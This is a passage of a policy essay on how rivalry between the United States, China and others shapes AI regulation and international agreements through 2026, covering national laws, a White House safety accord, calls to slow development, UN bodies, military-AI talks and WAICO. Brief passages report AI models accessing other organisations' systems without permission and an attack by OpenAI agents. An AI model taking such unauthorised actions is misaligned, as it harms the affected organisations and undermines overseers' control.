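Competitiveness was an open motive. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in his 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of its technology rules. Vice-President JD Vance added pressure in Paris in February 2025, when he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The Commission also had a practical problem, because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late and several member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the Act.

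The proposal left in place most of the duties for general-purpose models, including the safety duties for the most powerful ones, which had begun to apply in August 2025. These would have been the obvious rules to postpone if Brussels had mainly wanted to help Mistral catch up with OpenAI. The delay to other rules helped banks, recruiters and manufacturers that use AI more than it helped AI developers such as Mistral.

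Britain comes closer to Abiri's account. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they were planning a broader bill for a later session of Parliament. Meanwhile, a dispute over whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission had made any AI bill harder to pass.

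US deregulation seems to have influenced the UK and the EU more than it has influenced China. If so, the pressure to deregulate is strongest among allies that compete for American investment, and the rivalry with China affects them mainly through US policy.

### Governments that added rules

China kept regulating AI after the American repeal. In March 2025 it issued rules requiring both visible labels and labels hidden in the file for AI-generated text, images, audio and video, which took effect that September. Beijing clearly believes it can impose some rules without losing the AI race, although it accepts their drawbacks partly because they help it control what people read. The labelling rules do little to stop a developer from losing control of a model.

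South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must label generative AI, manage the risks of systems used in areas such as health care, and take extra precautions with very large models. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It seems to have done so for fear of driving companies away, since South Korea wants to be one of the world's leading AI powers.

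California is a better test of whether companies leave, because so many frontier developers are based there. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of large models take precautions against catastrophic harm, after companies warned that it would push innovation elsewhere. A year later he signed a milder law. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Companies did not leave in large numbers, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to stricter rules, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford to publish a safety plan.

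### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his new official term for all AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control for frontier models:

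1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the internal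 controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These dates make the promises easier to check, but breaking them still carries no legal penalty. An auditor that a company chooses and pays also has a reason not to be too critical, a familiar problem in accounting. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

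Even so, an administration that had promised to win the race asked its leading companies for more oversight after a run of accidents, including four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Fear of an accident at home can evidently push a government towards more safeguards even while it fears its rival. The accord also avoids the usual objection to safety rules, because all six companies accept the same controls and none of the controls limits speed.

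### Calls to slow down together

A limit on speed is harder, since a company that slows down alone may only fall behind its competitors. Axios reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. The number later passed 1,300.

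The letter's signatories wanted Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI supported the letter in similar terms (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The request costs the companies nothing today, so it is weak evidence of how they would behave if a real slowdown threatened their sales.

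These tools are mainly ways to verify what others are doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that they would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other, as inspections did for nuclear weapons. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare such measures before anyone needs them. It also proposes joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. In a stag hunt, such reassurance could be enough for both sides to cooperate. But automated research can run in data centres that also serve ordinary customers, so it would be harder to inspect than a single enormous training run.

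Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries, but in September 2026 he called for a slower pace. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the OpenAI agents' attack showed what a more capable group of agents might do. He also thinks extra time is more useful now, because researchers can learn far more about alignment from current models than from those of 2023.

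He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. This would need government help, since competition law can treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

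In November, Amodei turned to legislation, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. It also reportedly delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can therefore slow down a little on its own, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay it would have needed anyway.

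### China and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to the fear of China by arguing that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. He therefore supports both slower development at home and bills to tighten chip controls.

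In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities sets its safety level at its margin divided by enmity, so a larger margin allows more caution if enmity stays the same. For example, using invented numbers, a leader with a margin of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If chip controls increase the margin to 0.5 but also raise enmity to 1, the safety level is still 0.5. Controls that anger Beijing could therefore cancel the extra caution that a larger margin would allow.

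A wait of 60 to 90 days would also use up much of a lead of only months. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depend on American models and published research, because they would have less to copy during the wait. Nobody knows how large this effect would be.

Other critics worry less about China than about Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks described the November plan as regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. People who want more regulation share the concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is necessary,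 but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one, unless the law exempts it. Chip controls hurt Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. But the waiting period would hurt the leader most, because its rivals could catch up while it waited. The best protection against regulatory capture would be to have Congress and independent experts set the thresholds, with companies supplying evidence but not drafting the law.

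Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. He has said that safety is up to developers and that concern about AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The EU is using both regulation and liability, with stricter product liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei also wants both, and would let American states go further than federal law in most areas.

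Liability lets courts punish carelessness without anyone having to predict which tests will matter. But it works poorly for disasters so large that no company could pay for them, since a developer cannot lose more than it owns. It also does little to reassure a rival government, because an American company's fear of lawsuits does not show Beijing how fast that company is moving.

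## How rivalry blocks or dilutes international agreements

An agreement with limits that each side could check might reassure Beijing, even if an American company's fear of lawsuits does not. Governments have adopted many international texts on AI since 2023, but hardly any contain such limits. Sometimes a powerful state refuses to sign. In other cases, negotiators weaken the wording until everyone can accept it, or leave out military uses, where rivals fear each other most. The remaining commitments usually have no enforcement mechanism.

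### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, a year after the United States banned sales of advanced chips to China. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with twenty-six others and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They promised to study the danger together but accepted no limits on their own developers.

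In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to work out at what point a model's risks become severe. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish how they would measure severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set themselves.

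These were the most concrete commitments in the series, but nobody can enforce them. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google denied it, and no institution had the job of deciding who was right.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which included safety as one of several aims. China signed it. *Global AI governance at a crossroads* (Nawar) gives the number of signatories as 58, while GIGA (2025), a German research institute, gives 62, perhaps because some countries signed late.

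According to Nawar, Washington and London both complained that the statement lacked "operational clarity" and did too little about national security. That complaint is easier to believe from Britain, which had organised the Bletchley summit. The United States was probably more worried that the statement might lead to the "excessive regulation" that Vice-President Vance attacked in his speech in Paris, so the two allies seem to have refused for opposite reasons.

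A year later, 86 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China. Nawar argues that American policy had not changed. Michael Kratsios of the White House told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. In Nawar's view, the United States rejected the Paris statement because it could lead to international constraints, and accepted the New Delhi declaration because it was voluntary. But the Paris statement was not binding either, so American officials must have objected to where they thought it would lead, or to words such as "inclusive", which they were then removing from policy at home.

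| Summit | Countries | United States | China | Main point of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Signed | Did not sign | Governments should define severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 to 62 | Did not sign | Signed | AI should be inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 | Signed | Signed | More countries should benefit from AI |

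The number of signatories tripled between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but the later declaration left out the shared warning about catastrophe. Rivalry explains only part of this change. Many of the new signatories were developing countries, whose governments tend to worry more about getting access to AI than about losing control of a frontier model, and India had good reason to write a declaration that suited them. The omission still matters, because in a stag hunt a joint warning gives each side at least weak evidence that the other is worried too.

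### Resolutions, a panel and a dialogue at the UN

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024 without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China proposed the second, in July, on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution. Agreement was easier because both resolutions cover only civilian AI.

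That September, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which all 193 members committed themselves to closer cooperation on AI, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports. The Assembly set up two bodies under the compact in August 2025, neither of which deals with military AI:

- *The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* has forty members, who serve for three years as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. They assess existing research on the benefits and risks of AI and publish a yearly summary, which may inform policy but not prescribe it.
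- *The Global Dialogue on AI Governance* is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It can't make binding rules.

The United States opposed even an advisory UN panel on AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. China and many American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate accused the UN of overreach.

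The first Global Dialogue brought delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 people to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. They worked from the panel's preliminary report, whose findings included the spread of sexual deepfakes and a lack of reliable ways to evaluate AI agents. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the main proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested agreeing by 2027 on common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting incidents.

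Chatham House concedes that none of this can bind the United States or China, but it could still be useful to everyone else. If several governments accepted the same tests, a developer in a small country could test its system once instead of paying for a separate certificate in each market.

In the UN general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). China and the United States still disagreed about what the UN should do. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, although it is also setting up its own organisation. Kratsios had told the Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, and President Trump was still describing AI as a contest to be won.

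Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the panel and the dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that getting American support for a larger UN role would be "an extremely uphill task". The next chance to strengthen either body is a review in 2027 or 2028.

In November 2026, UN members split over a Russian draft resolution that was hardly more ambitious than the earlier ones. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and expressed support for the panel and the dialogue. The General Assembly's economic committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

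The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a full part in the next dialogue.

Many of the countries that voted no had accepted similar ideas in 2024 and 2025. Russia's sponsorship probably lost the draft some votes, since European governments are reluctant to give Moscow a diplomatic success during the war in Ukraine. But the procedural complaints may have been sincere, and another sponsor that moved as early might also have met resistance.

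### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of forty-six countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. Countries that join the treaty, called the Framework Convention on AI, must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions.

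The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed. But it takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it, meaning formally agreed to be bound. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

The negotiators also left large gaps in the convention. They excluded national defence and let governments exempt whatever they do to protect national security. Each government can either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with companies through other appropriate measures. American negotiators had wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a country chose to include companies. Governments that join will report to each other on their actions, but no court can penalise them for doing too little.

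China took no part in these talks, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. Friendly governments weakened the convention themselves, which is good evidence that great-power rivalry is not to blame for every weak agreement. Rivalry may still explain the exclusion of defence, since governments with enemies could want to exempt their armies even when those enemies are not part of the talks, but it is a poor explanation for the leeway on private companies.

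### Summits on military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, compares their results. More than fifty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final text in The Hague in 2023. More than sixty endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, including the United States but not China. Both powers declined to endorse the text in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

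Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the A Coruña declaration on military AI on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration*, kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan.

The countries that endorsed the text of REAIM (2026) agreed that armies should test AI systems for the tasks they will perform, train the people who operate them, and keep records so that investigators can find out what went wrong. But governments need only "consider" assessing risks before they use a system. They should share information about their policies "where consistent with national security", so a government could follow the text without telling its rivals anything.

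RSIS points out that the text omits three of the five main recommendations from the summits' expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over nuclear launch decisions, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts. The Seoul text had at least called for human control over nuclear decisions. Dropping that call did not persuade the United States or China to sign, and they probably did not object to the principle itself, since both had accepted it in a bilateral statement in 2024.

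The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", a comparison that The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* also uses. He thought that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

Several other delegates, in Waldersee (2026), *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, attribute some countries' hesitation to tension between the United States and Europe. RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland, which Europeans feared the United States might annex, and a delay of several months that cost the summit some momentum. These explanations are more plausible for the smaller countries that stayed away. Most of them have no prospect of leading in military AI, so they had little to lose by accepting limits on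 it.

### Votes on weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The General Assembly's disarmament committee has passed a resolution on them every year since 2023. In 2025 it also voted on military AI in general and on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
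| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

In 2023, Russia and India voted against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained, according to a UN summary of the meeting. Since 2018, China has supported a ban on using such weapons, but it defines the unacceptable ones narrowly. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, and few generals would want such a weapon.

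Support for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons has stayed high. It dipped in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and recovered in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But the resolutions don't bind even the countries that vote for them.

The United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024. In November 2025 it voted against a similar one, whose main practical measure was a three-day meeting. The other votes against it came from Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared the resolution would be a first step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

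Klare links the American vote to President Trump's aim of winning the AI race and the technology industry's dislike of controls. Both probably mattered, but the United States was already competing with China in 2024. The biggest change between the two votes was the change of president.

RSIS found that every nuclear-armed state either voted against the resolution on nuclear command or abstained. American and Russian diplomats both opposed it. Each country may want to avoid restrictions because it fears the other, but both may also simply want to stop countries without nuclear weapons from telling them how to run their arsenals.

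### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The most natural forum for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule.

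In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross warned that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The International Committee of the Red Cross considered that month's draft from the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text that defines these weapons. By then, American and Russian objections had considerably weakened the experts' report.

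The members met in November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording of the drafts through the week. Løvold wants a treaty, which influences his commentary, but the sequence of drafts is revealing even without his commentary.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
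| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

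A clear majority had backed the first version, and a dozen countries had wanted to finish within one year. The majority dropped the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. This left open whether the result would be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

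Under the final decision, the expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss chairman, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward" and said a treaty mandate was impossible under the consensus rule. It is a step forward because the group now has a deadline and the job of writing an instrument, but Russia or the United States can veto that instrument in 2028 as easily as it could in 2026.

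Accounts differ slightly on who was to blame. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) mentions only Russia's opposition in its summary, although activists criticised both Russia and the United States. Russia made the last objections that night. The United States had preferred voluntary norms from the start, so it didn't need to block a text that Russia was already weakening.

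### Whether rivalry is the cause

If rivalry weakens agreements, they should be hardest to reach where military power is at stake, and the record fits this prediction. The UN General Assembly adopted its 2024 resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, but 52 states voted against or abstained on the one on nuclear command, and states at the weapons talks could not even agree to negotiate.

Agreements should also get weaker as relations between the great powers get worse, but the evidence fits this prediction less well. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration a year after the chip ban began, and both signed again in New Delhi after more than two further years of export controls and retaliation. Rivals can evidently agree on a text that requires nothing of them, so rivalry seems to affect how much they will promise more than whether they will sign.

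Russia attributes its refusal to *disagreement about the law*. It holds that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while most governments at the conference thought those laws were not designed for machines that choose targets. But Friday's draft in Geneva was largely about codifying existing law, with new rules only where appropriate. A government that simply thought existing law was sufficient could have accepted the draft with little difficulty, so Russia's refusal suggests that it wanted to avoid any binding commitment. Russia is also fighting a war in which both sides use increasingly autonomous drones.

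*Distrust of the UN* explains some American votes better than fear of China does. The United States voted against appointing the members of a scientific panel that summarises research, although the panel would not reduce its lead in AI. The Trump administration has also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, where that lead was not at stake. Its objection extends beyond the UN, since the Paris AI summit and the REAIM summits were not UN events. China may give the administration one more reason to reject international rules that it would dislike anyway.

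*Company lobbying* probably matters most for civilian rules, such as the Council of Europe's flexible treatment of private firms. It is a less convincing explanation for the failure in Geneva, because the dispute over autonomous weapons began years before ChatGPT. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all supported a slower pace of AI development, but Washington still opposed a binding weapons treaty in November. Oweke complains that the companies call on governments to act together and then "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN. Their absence makes the UN's discussions less well informed, but it doesn't show that they told Washington how to vote.

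The speed of the technology is a problem for bodies that report once a year. David Edelman, a former American official interviewed in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), thinks international organisations may struggle even more than national governments to keep up. He adds that talks between governments usually exclude companies, although companies developed most of the technology and no state has a monopoly on it. But speed can't be the main reason for the result in Geneva, because the diplomats there had been talking for twelve years and had agreed on a definition two months earlier.

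Edelman says the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other on AI, but both fear that terrorists or criminals will use it for biological or cyber attacks. His account also suggests that distrust alone does not explain why agreements fail. A shared fear can support an agreement without trust, provided neither side has to give up something it wants to use against the other.

The lack of international agreements may also intensify rivalry. GIGA argues that governments are competing harder to secure chips, data and markets for themselves because no multilateral rules are in sight. The same question of cause and effect arises with the London conference of 1933. The two effects are hard to separate with only three years of AI diplomacy to study, especially since the American president changed during that time.

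The consensus rule made it easy for two countries to defeat a proposal that, by Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 supported or were open to. Yet under the same rule, the convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, when no major power insisted on keeping them. Any member can veto a ban, but whether a great power does so depends on how useful the weapon is.

Løvold thinks that countries which want a treaty on autonomous weapons must now pursue it outside the CCW, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did in 1997 and 2008. Those treaties made the weapons harder to defend in public, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could have much stronger wording than anything under discussion in Geneva, but it would probably not apply to the United States or Russia, which did most to weaken the Geneva text.

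## Rival organisations and the countries between them

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may have to form a group without the great powers, which are forming their own groups in civilian AI. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed. Three weeks earlier, ten new partners had joined Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths.

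Organisations are worth competing over because the standards they spread can outlast a technical lead. The host of an organisation also gains influence over its agenda and wording. Turbov (2026) calls this influence "convening power" in *Beyond the AI arms race*, and thinks Western governments give it up when they focus only on the competition over models.

### How China got to WAICO

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened the thresholds in its chip export controls. He opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that keep other countries from developing AI, and he supported talks at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The complaint fits the original chip ban of 2022 well. It can't have been a reply to the new thresholds, because such a text takes more than a day to draft.

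China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation on 26 July 2025, at Shanghai's annual AI conference. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own plan for winning the AI race. Xi took the proposal to that autumn's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Tanner and colleagues point out that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting.

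In 2023 Xi wanted the UN to discuss creating an institution, but WAICO is independent and operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The UN does not seem to object. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's initiative, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports.

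Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the thirty-seven signatories, of which sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and all the G7 countries are not on the list. By November China's foreign ministry counted thirty-eight founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

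### What the members agreed to

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO's work covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, help members build skills, encourage open-source software, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. It should also promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. The matching service seems closer to trade promotion than regulation, but the clause on standards could become important if members start buying products that meet those standards.

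A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must attend for a Council meeting to be valid. Members first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With thirty-eight members, twenty-six would have to attend, and eighteen of them could then carry a decision. China has no veto, so other members could in principle outvote it, whereas nobody can outvote Russia or the United States at the weapons talks in Geneva.

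China's influence is more likely to come through money and people. Members will pay yearly contributions according to the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which include a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could therefore offer to pay for courses that train its future customers.

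Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first country to do so. Magliveras worries about delays by the other signatories, because with only three members, two could hold a meeting and settle everything between them, including the rules of procedure and financial rules that the Council still has to write.

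### What Washington offers instead

The American AI exports programme began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete AI systems for foreign buyers. Each system combines chips and data centres, tools for handling data, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support the chosen groups with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A ministry with few engineers might well prefer buying a complete system to assembling one from many suppliers.

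Pax Silica deals with the supply chain behind such systems. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. According to Tanner and colleagues, the second summit in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to twenty-four, and the new partners included Argentina, Chile, Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and thirty-four other countries also signed a statement at the summit supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

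The first Pax Silica project to receive funding is a platform that records the origin of chips, minerals and AI equipment so that trusted shipments can pass through ports faster. It starts with a pilot in Panama. The records could also help catch smuggled chips, which would give the US government a reason to pay for the platform even if it saved shippers little time.

The United States also held the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. On 2 September the G20's innovation ministers issued a statement that China joined. G20 statements are voluntary, so China gave up little by joining, but it evidently doesn't boycott a forum just because the United States is the host.

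| | Who takes part | What a country gets | What it gives in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Training, introductions to suppliers, a vote on common standards | Yearly contributions, and its name on a Chinese-led project |
| American AI exports programme | Individual buyers | A complete system, possibly with American finance | Dependence on American suppliers and export rules |
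| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, including the United States and the EU | A place in American-led supply chains, and a chance of small grants | Cooperation on supply-chain security, and shipments that are easier to trace |
| G20 statement | Governments including the United States and China | A text that both powers accept | No binding commitment |

Neither power has yet promised third countries much money through these groups. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres for South-East Asia and Africa, according to Graylin and colleagues. Even if every place went to WAICO's other thirty-seven signatories, each country would get about twenty-seven a year. The American government planned three Pax Silica grants of between $1 million and $50 million each. The maximum total, $150 million, is about 1 per cent of the research aid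 Japan has promised one chipmaker, Rapidus.

### Choosing a side, or both

The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. All other countries must rely on the remaining tenth or on rented machines. A middle power, a state with real influence but without the resources to lead in frontier AI alone, can choose either country as its supplier, deal with both, build what it can at home, or join forces with other states.

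The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest towards choosing a side. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the ruling family, sold its stakes in Chinese companies and began removing Chinese hardware after American officials raised concerns. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026. That summer the United States relaxed its chip curbs for the country following its support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline published alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If that support was the reason, access to American chips now depends partly on backing the United States in a war. Siding with the United States hasn't guaranteed reliable access to AI either, since Emirati users lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else.

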